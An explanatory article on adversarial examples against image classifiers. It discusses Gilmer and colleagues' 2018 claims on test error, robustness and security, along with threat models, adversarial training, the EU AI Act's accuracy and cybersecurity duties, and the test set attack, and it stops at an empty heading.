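# Test error, robustness and security in vision systems when the attacker is unknown

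## Test error, adversarial examples and robustness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", to a picture. Companies use classifiers to unlock phones and catch forbidden uploads, so some people have reasons to make them fail, and a research field has developed around defending them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that a defence should count by default as a loss of security if it worsens test error, meaning that the classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures: "Degrading test error should be assumed to make a system less secure." They also wrote that without certainty about what attackers can and cannot do, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security". Robustness is roughly a classifier's ability to keep giving right answers when somebody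 tampers slightly with the picture.

Many published defences increased robustness but also led to some extra mistakes on ordinary pictures. Their designers accepted this trade-off and presented the robustness as security.

### What a test set measures

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. To train one, developers feed it labelled pictures and adjust the parameters so as to shrink the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer departs from the correct label. A network can do well on its training pictures by memorising them. Developers therefore hold some labelled pictures back, and this held-out collection is the test set. Test error is the share of it that the finished model gets wrong; clean accuracy is one minus test error. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*,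 write the quantity as an average over the test set, which for plain right-or-wrong scoring of n pictures comes to

$$\text{test error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq y_i\right]$$

Here f(x) is the model's answer for picture x, y is the correct label, and the summed term is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes on 10,000 test images.

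The test error on those 10,000 digits matters as an estimate of the expected error, which is the share of mistakes the model would make over an endless supply of new pictures from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for the estimate to hold. The test pictures must have played no part in building the model, and there must be enough of them. (With 10,000 pictures and a test error of 5%, chance typically moves the estimate by about 0.2 percentage points, so the number of pictures is rarely the problem.) The hardest condition to meet is that the pictures be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that they all come from one source, with each kind of picture turning up as often as it did in training. "Independent" means that drawing one picture does not make any other more likely.

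*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that under i.i.d. sampling, the test data has the same correlations as the training data. A model that recognises cows by the grass around them will therefore score well as long as the cows in the test images are also standing on grass.

The condition can fail even without an attacker. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, by imitating the original collection procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that established models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept the same ranking. Recht's group attributed the drop to subtle distribution shift, a difference between the pictures a model trained on and those it later processes.

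An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the write-up of a lecture to a security workshop, distinguishes two ways of doing this. The attacker can send unusual inputs that the original source would hardly ever produce, so the inputs are no longer identically distributed. Or the attacker can find one image that the model gets wrong and submit it at every attempt, so the inputs are no longer independent. A model with a test error of 1% can then fail every time.

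### Small changes that flip answers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a network can misclassify an image that looks almost identical to one it classifies correctly. They took a correctly classified picture x, picked a wrong label, and used optimisation to search for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label. Unlike training, this process changed the pixels and kept the network's parameters fixed. On AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, the method made the network label a series of correctly classified photographs "ostrich", using changes that people could barely see.

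Experiments on handwritten digits show that adversarial changes can do far more damage than random noise. One small network had a test error of 1.54%, but adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

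Szegedy and colleagues named the altered pictures "adversarial examples", but the term has since widened. Goodfellow, who coined it while co-writing that paper, now prefers to define adversarial examples as "inputs to machine learning models that an attacker has intentionally designed" to cause a mistake, and Gilmer and colleagues adopt the same definition. This definition does not require any change to an existing picture. Goodfellow counts his unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", because he had deliberately looked for a context that would defeat the model. A change to a given starting picture is called a perturbation. Attacks of the broad kind are older than the neural-network literature. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues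 (2025) trace adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004.

### Putting a limit on the change

To compare defences, researchers needed a fixed rule for which perturbations to allow. The usual rule limits a perturbation's size, measured across the pixels by an l_p norm, to at most ε (epsilon). The permitted images form a region around the original image called a norm ball.

A digital picture is a list of numbers, commonly one value from 0 to 255 for each of three colours at each pixel. The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest amount by which any single number changes. If three values are 120, 45 and 200 and the l-infinity limit is 8, changing them to 128, 37 and 203 is allowed, because no value changes by more than 8. Changing them to 131, 45 and 200 is not, because one value changes by 11. The l_2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, ranks these perturbations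 the other way round. It is √(64 + 64 + 9), or about 11.7, for the first and 11 for the second, so an l_2 limit of 11.5 would allow only the second. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 appears in their papers as 8/255. That is a standard setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases the l-infinity limit on the precision of the data. An 8-bit picture discards differences finer than 1/255 of the range, so such differences should not change a classifier's answer. The paper also proposes an explanation for why tiny perturbations do so much damage. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in whichever direction the sign of its weight makes harmful,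 the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 picture holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96 times the average weight size. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 1.7 times the average weight size when the weights are all about equally large.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then changed every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. With ε set to a generous limit of 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of black-and-white digits.

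### Robust accuracy

The standard score for a defence is robust accuracy: the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the worst permitted change that the evaluation could find. Gilmer and colleagues write the matching error rate, and one minus their expression gives

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\left[\mathbf{1}\left[f(x+\delta_{\text{adv}})=y\right]\right],\qquad \delta_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\;L(x+\delta,y)$$

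The right-hand part describes the attack, which uses the perturbation δ within the limit that makes the loss L largest. The left-hand part takes the average (E) of that loss over pictures drawn at random from the ordinary distribution p. The score therefore reflects the worst change to each picture, but only an average over pictures, and Gilmer and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case guarantee.

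In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Out of 1,000 test pictures, it misclassifies about 64 without any attack and another 183 once an attack has altered them, and it classifies the remaining 753 correctly in both cases. An attacker given a random picture therefore fails about three times in four, but one who can choose the picture can pick from the 247 that the model gets wrong. The score doesn't measure robustness to changes that are larger than the limit or of another kind.

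Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a picture's robust radius as the size of the smallest perturbation that alters the model's answer. Robust accuracy is in principle the share of pictures that the model gets right and whose radius exceeds ε, but computing it exactly is intractable in general for neural networks. Evaluators instead run attacks and count the pictures that the model still gets right, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Gilmer and colleagues noted that by mid-2018, three papers had shown a total of 18 proposed defences to be less robust than first reported. Evaluators now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks, and Bunzel's robust accuracy figures come from it. The alternative is certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the limit changes the answer. Such proofs often establish a smaller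 radius than the true one.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a single problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. In practice this becomes a loop with two steps. The first searches for the worst change. Starting from a training picture, the program works out which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, moves every pixel a little that way, pulls back any value that has strayed beyond ε, and repeats. The second step trains on what the search found: it keeps the true label and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture. The loop then goes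 on to more pictures, with fresh perturbations aimed at the model as it now is.

Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training, with a one-step attack, to cut a digit classifier's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained with an attack that takes repeated steps and reached a robust accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

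Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, as Vassilev and colleagues note. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended one. A developer who adopts adversarial training will normally accept more mistakes on ordinary images in return for fewer on perturbed ones. The two claims of 2018 are about whether that trade-off improves security.

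### The dispute of 2018

Defence papers of the period tended to assume that robustness to small perturbations provided security. Mądry and colleagues concluded from their results that "secure neural networks are within reach", and wrote of a security guarantee against any adversary. Such language was common. By their own definitions, however, the guarantee covered only perturbations inside the chosen set, and they left broader notions of similarity between pictures to future work. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent papers that used what they called the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn picture and may perturb it within an l_p limit.

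"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) objected that papers on defending against adversarial examples studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Gilmer et al. looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and could not find a compelling one. They argued that security work should begin by describing what actual attackers want and can do, and drew up a taxonomy for this purpose. They still saw value in the existing research, and proposed that researchers present it as a contribution to machine learning, where errors are worth removing regardless of who finds them.

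Part of the dispute is over the term "threat model". In security it means an account of an attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted actions and limits. In much of the robustness literature it has narrowed to a way of measuring change plus a threshold, which is how *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) formally defines it. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) extends this complaint to defences that come with proofs, arguing that current research on them is out of line with security needs and may even do harm. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling images and text.

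The two claims come at the end of a six-point summary, and both are qualified. "Should be assumed" sets a presumption that evidence can overturn, since elsewhere in the paper Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone whose defence raises test error to argue why the intended application can tolerate it. The claim about robustness is conditional. If a defender knows that the attacker will accept any wrong answer, has to start from a random picture and cannot change it by more than ε, then robust accuracy, if measured well, is the rate at which the attacker fails, so its bearing on security is clear.

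If a rise in test error counts against a system's security by default, but a rise in robust accuracy does not count in its favour, the difference needs an argument. Test error also measures performance on one particular source of images, and an attacker need not draw from that source. One of the five authors, Ian Goodfellow, raised roughly this objection in a subsection under his name alone, arguing that an i.i.d. test set need not reflect the conditions a deployed model will face. He was not defending the norm-ball games, which he had described in a workshop lecture a few weeks earlier as "not relevant for most practical purposes".

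## What an attacker can and cannot do

A face-recognition model that sorts holiday photographs well may not be secure enough to control a door lock. Few people gain anything when a photograph is filed under the wrong name, but a burglar who can pass for the owner gains a lot. Nobody can therefore judge the model's security without considering how it is used.

### Security and robustness

Security is a relation between a whole system, a goal that somebody wants to achieve against the owner's wishes, and the constraints on that person. The system is secure to the extent that nobody working under those constraints can achieve the goal. If S is the system, G the goal and A the set of attacks that the constraints leave open, the attacker's best chance is

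$$\text{best chance}(S,G,A)=\max_{a\in A}\Pr\left[\text{attack } a \text{ on } S \text{ achieves } G\right]$$

The system includes everything between the attacker and the goal: the model, the cameras, the staff, any limit on attempts and whatever happens after a mistake. It does not have to include machine learning, since camouflage and disguises also work on human guards.

Robustness, by contrast, is a property of a model and a set Δ of changes to its input. Robust accuracy measures it with a norm ball as Δ, and the calculation ignores both the system around the model and the attacker's goal. If the attacker's best option lies outside Δ, higher robust accuracy need not reduce their chance of success at all.

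Security can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a phone's face model wrongly accepts one in a thousand of a thief's disguises, and each disguise is an independent try. The thief gets in about 0.5% of the time if the phone requires a passcode after five failures, and about 63% of the time if it allows a thousand tries. Gilmer and colleagues mention other protections that don't change the classifier. A voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and a social network could ban a user who tries to upload pornography.

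The probability that an attack succeeds doesn't measure how much harm it does. Vassilev and colleagues gauge security by risk, which covers both how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Designers of spam filters have long taken severity into account, because losing an important email does more harm than letting an advertisement through. In the definitions of Marco Barreno and colleagues, the attacker and the defender each assign a cost to every label that the system might give an input. Gilmer and colleagues extend Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but simplify these costs to success or failure.

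### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what G and A contain. The goal is targeted if the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Someone who wants a door's entry system to identify them as the company's director and let them in has a targeted goal, while someone who wants a camera not to recognise them has an untargeted one. Untargeted goals are usually easier to achieve because more answers count as success.

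Gilmer and colleagues equate an attacker's success with a labelling error. They warn that if an attacker has an easier route that needs no labelling error, a study of adversarial examples may miss something important about that system's security.

Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the model, including its training data and architecture. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about its internals, though they can often submit inputs and see the outputs. Keeping a model secret gives only partial protection, because an attacker can train a substitute, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real target. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain that most robustness research assumes a white-box attacker because this permits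 the strongest attacks and follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system's security should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Gilmer and colleagues agree that defenders should count on little staying secret, but they warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make a threat model too pessimistic, since someone posting forbidden pictures on a social network, for example, is unlikely to have the platform's training set.

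The number of attempts matters most to attackers who have to learn by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. A program with unlimited access to an online service can easily send that many, but a person can't if the service will close their only account after the first offence.

Effort and money limit attackers as well. Companies that use statistical malware detectors often assume that a motivated programmer could fool the detectors. They can still be useful if they catch unsophisticated attackers or rely on features of the malicious program that take a lot of effort or money to alter.

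Another part of the threat model is who moves first. If attackers must choose a method before they see the defence, the method produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender must publish a finished model first, attackers can study it and tailor their inputs to its weaknesses. Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli called defences "reactive" if they adapt to attacks already under way and "proactive" if they anticipate them.

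Several groups proposed detectors to tell adversarial examples from ordinary pictures. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then bypassed ten detection methods. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the detectors had failed as proactive defences, but that nobody had settled whether they might be useful as reactive ones. In spam filtering, for example, spammers and defenders take turns indefinitely, so a filter that works only until spammers adapt can still be worth deploying. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules in each paper might have avoided the cycle of claims and refutations about detectors.

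Finally, a threat model must specify where the attacker's image comes from. Barreno and colleagues distinguished a spammer who must get one particular message through a filter from one who is content to get any message through. The second spammer has far more freedom, because they can replace a blocked message with a different one. Attackers who may choose their own image have the same freedom.

The idea of a starting image sometimes makes no sense. When a person arrives at a checkpoint in a disguise, the guards have never seen the undisguised face, so it does not matter how different the disguise makes the person look. The disguise must still be able to exist as a physical object and work in front of a camera. Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical limits as a separate constraint that can apply to any kind of attacker.

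### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues call the attacker's set of options the action space, and they describe five.

The first is the **indistinguishable perturbation**. The attacker receives a random picture and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect, even when comparing it with the original. Norm-bounded perturbations are similar but not equivalent. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes values by the full 255 wherever pure black meets pure white, while a common l-infinity limit is 8. The l_2 norm is also an imperfect measure of visible change, because two pictures can be the same l_2 distance from an original even though one looks much more altered. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

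With a **content-preserving perturbation**, the attacker again has to work from a given picture, but may change it as obviously as they like if it still shows the same thing. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers will notice the changes but won't mind, because they want to watch the fight for free. In another case, a harasser posts compromising images of a particular person on a social network that filters such images. The people who see them are neither helping the harasser nor guarding against the attack, and they only need to be able to recognise the victim.

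A **non-suspicious input** is any input that would look real to a human observer. Suppose a venue uses cameras to compare every visitor's face with a blocklist of banned people. Guards at the entrance do not know the banned faces, but they check that each visitor's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. A group of banned people needs to get any one of its members inside. That member can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face, whether or not it resembles their own. If there are no guards, the disguise does not have to look like a real face.

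Gilmer and colleagues found it harder to construct a case involving audio. An attacker might hide a command to a voice assistant inside an innocent-sounding voicemail or advertisement. The disguise matters only if someone is in the room listening and the assistant does not announce aloud what it is about to do. They concede that real products may not meet these conditions.

With a **content-constrained input**, the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. Spammers who put advertisements into images to get past text filters compose those images from scratch. They have no original to stay close to, and the image may look suspicious as long as people can read the advertisement. Malware authors can write a program in countless ways, as long as it runs and does its damage. Trolls who want to get an objectionable picture onto a social network can use any objectionable picture.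 The harasser in the earlier example is more constrained, needing a picture of one particular victim.

Designers can build defences around a constraint of this kind. David Sculley and colleagues noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling words that filters associate with spam, and designed a filter to withstand this. Gilmer and colleagues cite the work as a model for security research because it countered a tactic that attackers were actually using, even though the filter could still make mistakes in the worst case.

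The last space is the **unconstrained input**, where the attacker may submit anything. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition has to put a physical object in front of the sensor, but the object doesn't have to resemble any particular starting image or fool any bystander.

The list is not strictly ordered from most to least constrained. A spam image may look too strange to count as non-suspicious, and a disguise that gets past the guards carries no payload. A defence against one kind of attacker may therefore do nothing against another, even if neither has more freedom overall.

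### Looking for an attacker who must stay invisible

Gilmer and colleagues found a compelling attacker for every action space except indistinguishable perturbation, in which the attacker can make only changes that people cannot see. Attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, because they can deny what they did more easily or use the same trick for longer before anybody catches on. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one or begin with a different picture. A defence that blocks only invisible changes therefore removes the attacker's preferred option but leaves others.

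The researchers reviewed the examples that defence papers had offered. In one, a driver alters a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver has some reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police stop the car. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone ticketed by mistake can challenge the ticket. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph, or a little fake mud, would defeat the human reviewer as well as the software.

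Another example was a cheque altered so that a bank's neural network reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A teller who later compared the cheque with the transaction would see the mismatch, so ordinary forgery might work better. A third example was a pair of printed spectacles that makes a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone allowed to enter. If a guard also compares faces, a good prosthetic mask would work better, because it could fool both the guard and the system.

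Five researchers did this search in 2018, and they allowed that a realistic case might still be found. The search still shifts the burden of argument to designers who claim that resistance to tiny changes improves security, because they can be asked to name an attacker who is limited to such changes.

### The stop sign

The most common example in the defence papers was a stop sign. An attacker makes small changes to the sign, and a self-driving car fails to recognise it and drives into the junction. Researchers had made the threat look practical by fooling a classifier with black and white stickers on real signs. The stickers were easy to see, so the experiment broke the usual rule that perturbations must be small, unless one measured size by the number of altered pixels.

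Gilmer and colleagues asked what somebody who wanted to cause a crash would do. Making a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise and effort, and the sign may not fool the particular model in the car. It also has to work in different light and from different distances and angles. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and succeeds every time, since no classifier can recognise a stop sign that no longer faces the road. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another sign. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), an essay on the website Modern Descartes, suggests hanging a fake tree branch in front of it, which most passers-by would not question.

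Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign that they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A car must cope with these things to be safe even if nobody attacks it, and ways of coping, such as checking for cross traffic, also give some protection against vandals, whatever method they use. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubted the value of a classifier that misses more ordinary signs in exchange for resisting imperceptible changes.

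The argument that an attacker could knock the sign down is hard to answer if the attacker wants to cause a crash at a given junction. But a fallen sign is obvious to human drivers, who may slow down or report it. An attacker who wants the hazard to last for weeks, or to affect only one company's cars, therefore has a reason to leave the sign legible to people. Even that attacker could use stickers that pass for ordinary graffiti, so the appropriate constraint would be that the input must not look suspicious, with no limit on the size of the change.

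Unrealistic constraints can still make a useful toy problem. Gilmer and colleagues note that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solutions might carry over to harder settings. Schwinn and colleagues add that a meaningful test needs some limit, because an attacker with no limits can typically get past every defence.

### Accuracy, robustness and security in official texts

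Official documents now distinguish test error, robustness and security, though they define them differently. In their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev and colleagues equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance. They measure security by risk and decline to recommend an acceptable level, because that depends on the application.

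They also leave plain inaccuracy out of their taxonomy because it causes failures without any adversary. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it complicates the claim about test error. An attacker can exploit a mistake the model would have made anyway, which makes the mistake a problem of both accuracy and security. Their terms also partly overlap, since they describe robustness as the ability to withstand security and privacy challenges.

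*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and covers each in separate paragraphs. Providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. The article describes robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which providers may achieve with backups. It describes cybersecurity as resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance.

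The Act treats adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity. The article describes them as inputs designed to make a model err and does not require that they resemble another input. A provider who reports robust accuracy against norm-bounded attacks therefore gives evidence about what the Act calls cybersecurity, even though researchers call the property robustness. The Act distinguishes the two by the cause of a failure, so dirt on an entrance camera is a matter of robustness if the wind blew it there and plausibly one of cybersecurity if an intruder smeared it there, even if the model receives the same picture.

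Like the definition of security above, the article ties protection to context. It requires technical solutions to suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks" but gives no numerical thresholds. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, aai-institute's engineering guide to the Act, points out that the law does not clearly define these three terms.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed the application of Article 15 without changing its wording. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their role in regulated products. Under the amendment, a high-risk system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a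 law on the security of digital products, and meets certain of its conditions will count as satisfying Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provider will still have to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would give them a presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

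## Why more test error can help an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues supported their claim about test error with what they called the test set attack, which takes no skill. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Every defence they had surveyed left some test error, so the attack worked against all of them. They also cited eleven papers whose defences had increased test error, making the defended models "actually more vulnerable to the test set attack than an undefended model".

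For this one attack the statement is true by definition, because the chance that a random test picture defeats the model is the test error. Turning it into a claim about the security of real systems takes four premises, which Gilmer and colleagues did not list in this form:

- The attacker can submit natural images.
- An ordinary mistake gives the attacker what they want.
- The attacker has a limited number of attempts.
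- The test set resembles the pictures that the attacker would submit.

If all four are true, a defence that raises test error also raises the attacker's chance of success.

### How many tries it takes

Let r be the test error. If each picture is an independent draw from the source of the test set, the attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. The chance of finding at least one in n tries is

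$$P(n)=1-(1-r)^n$$

because (1 − r)^n is the chance that the model gets all n pictures right.

| Tries | Test error 2% | Test error 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 30 | 45% | 79% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

An attacker with a single try succeeds two and a half times as often against a model with 5% test error as against one with 2%. With a thousand tries, the attacker is nearly certain to beat either. The difference between the two success rates, in percentage points, is largest at about 30 tries, so the extra error does the most harm when attackers get a few dozen attempts. If the owner can't limit attempts at all, reducing test error from 5% to 2% only delays the attacker slightly.

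The tries are independent only if each one uses a new picture. Most classifiers are deterministic, so they always produce the same output for the same picture. A harasser who has one photograph of the victim and doesn't alter it gets only one real try, however often they upload it.

The differences between real models can be larger than in the table. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's benchmark has a test error of 6.4%, compared with about 0.5% for the best undefended one. A test set attacker would need about 16 tries on average against the first and about 200 against the second.

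### A floor under the success rate

Test error also limits how well a defence can do against cleverer attackers. Suppose the attacker receives a randomly drawn picture and may apply any change δ from a permitted set Δ. If Δ includes making no change, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x+\delta)\neq y\right]\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbf{1}\left[f(x)\neq y\right]\right]=r$$

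The left-hand side is the success rate of the best attack within the set. It can't fall below r, because the attacker doesn't need to change the pictures that the model already gets wrong. This holds for norm balls, visible changes and any other set that contains the original picture.

Test error sets a floor on an attacker's success rate, but raising that floor matters little if the actual rate is far above it. A white-box attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 defeats an ordinary undefended CIFAR-10 model nearly every time, but succeeds only about 25% of the time against Bunzel's most robust model. This attacker is much worse off even though the defence raised the floor from 0.5% to 6.4%. The same increase helps an attacker who can only submit natural pictures, because that attacker's success rate is the test error. Someone who knows which attacker to expect can choose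 the model accordingly. Gilmer and colleagues' presumption is for people who do not know, and it is justified only if there is some reason to think that the attacker limited to natural pictures is more likely.

### Natural pictures and useful mistakes

The test set attack describes a troll who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network well, because the troll can try existing pictures until one gets past the filter. It describes image spammers poorly, because they compose their own advertisements, and a filter's error rate on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to its error rate on those.

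Even when attackers can submit natural pictures, not every mistake helps them. Suppose a platform tests a filter on 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are forbidden. The old model lets through 50 forbidden pictures and blocks 90 innocent ones, a test error of 1.4%. The new model lets through 20 forbidden pictures and blocks 270 innocent ones, a test error of 2.9%. Test error has more than doubled because the new model blocks more innocent pictures, but an attacker's chance of getting a forbidden picture through on each try has fallen from 5% to 2%. Security depends on the rate of mistakes that serve the attacker's goal, so a rise in overall test error indicates worse security only if the defence also adds mistakes of that kind.

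The attack is less effective when the attacker needs one particular wrong label. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, suggests dividing r by the number of classes as a rough correction. At a test error of 2%, the attacker would then try about 500 pictures on a model with ten classes and 50,000 on a model with a thousand. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a class, the attack is no longer very effective even against an undefended model. The correction assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels. In practice, classifiers mostly confuse things that look alike, so an attacker will need far fewer tries to get a husky labelled as a malamute than as a teapot.

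The remaining premise is that attackers' pictures resemble the test set. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the test set attack with "Not Hotdog", a popular smartphone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. They searched Twitter for the app's hashtag and found many pictures that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The people who took them presumably had no expertise in machine learning and had no access to the model's design or training data. Gilmer and colleagues counted the plainer photographs as test set attacks. They conceded that the app's training data was unlikely to include a dachshund in costume, but thought the mistake resembled other failures to generalise.

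These posts are weak evidence of how often the app is fooled, because people post the pictures that fool it and nobody counted the ones that didn't. The posts do show that amateurs try to cause mistakes by looking for things shaped and coloured like a hot dog. Someone who does this will probably succeed more often than the test error suggests.

A designer can still use test error to choose between two models if the model with more test error also makes more mistakes on the pictures that attackers choose. Some evidence supports this when the new pictures come from a slightly different source. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, the models did worse on the new photographs but kept their ranking. Pictures that people have selected to confuse a model are a more severe change, and the ranking may not hold for them.

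### Errors by volume

Gilmer and colleagues also considered cases where nobody knows what attackers will submit. They thought it intuitive that attackers would have an easier time with a classifier whose errors take up more volume in the input space. The input space contains every possible picture as a point, with one dimension for each pixel value. The attacker's constraints limit the attack to a region of this space, and the points in that region that the model gets wrong are the error set. The more of the region the error set fills, the more likely an attacker is to hit one of its points, whatever method the attacker uses.

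Test error does not measure that volume. Natural photographs make up a minute part of the space, most of which looks like static, and the test set samples only the photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, measured something closer to it. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a picture, many times over, and recorded the share μ of noisy copies that the model got wrong. If the boundary of the error set is flat, as it is for a linear model, the straight-line distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

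$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left.

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the noise moves the picture by about 5.5. The nearest error is therefore more than twenty times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though the model classifies 99% of those copies correctly. The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, but for most of the pictures that Ford and colleagues tested, the nearest error they could find was roughly where the formula predicts. They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that applies to an error set of any shape. It implies that if the model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within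 the distance d that the formula gives for μ.

The formula shows that shrinking the error set does little to hinder an attacker who searches deliberately. Cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.01% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.37. Gilmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a synthetic dataset, in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below 10⁻⁸. They took this as a sign that it is hard to secure a model against a powerful adversary. It also suggests that shrinking the error set mainly hinders attackers who search at random.

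The volume of a model's errors can fall while its test error rises. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model could withstand more noise before its error rate reached 1%, so its error set filled less of the space around the pictures. Adversarial training usually raises test error on clean pictures. As they note, the two findings are compatible, because one concerns noisy pictures and the other clean ones. But judging security by the volume of errors may mean favouring a defence that does worse against the test set attack.

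### One mistake, repeated

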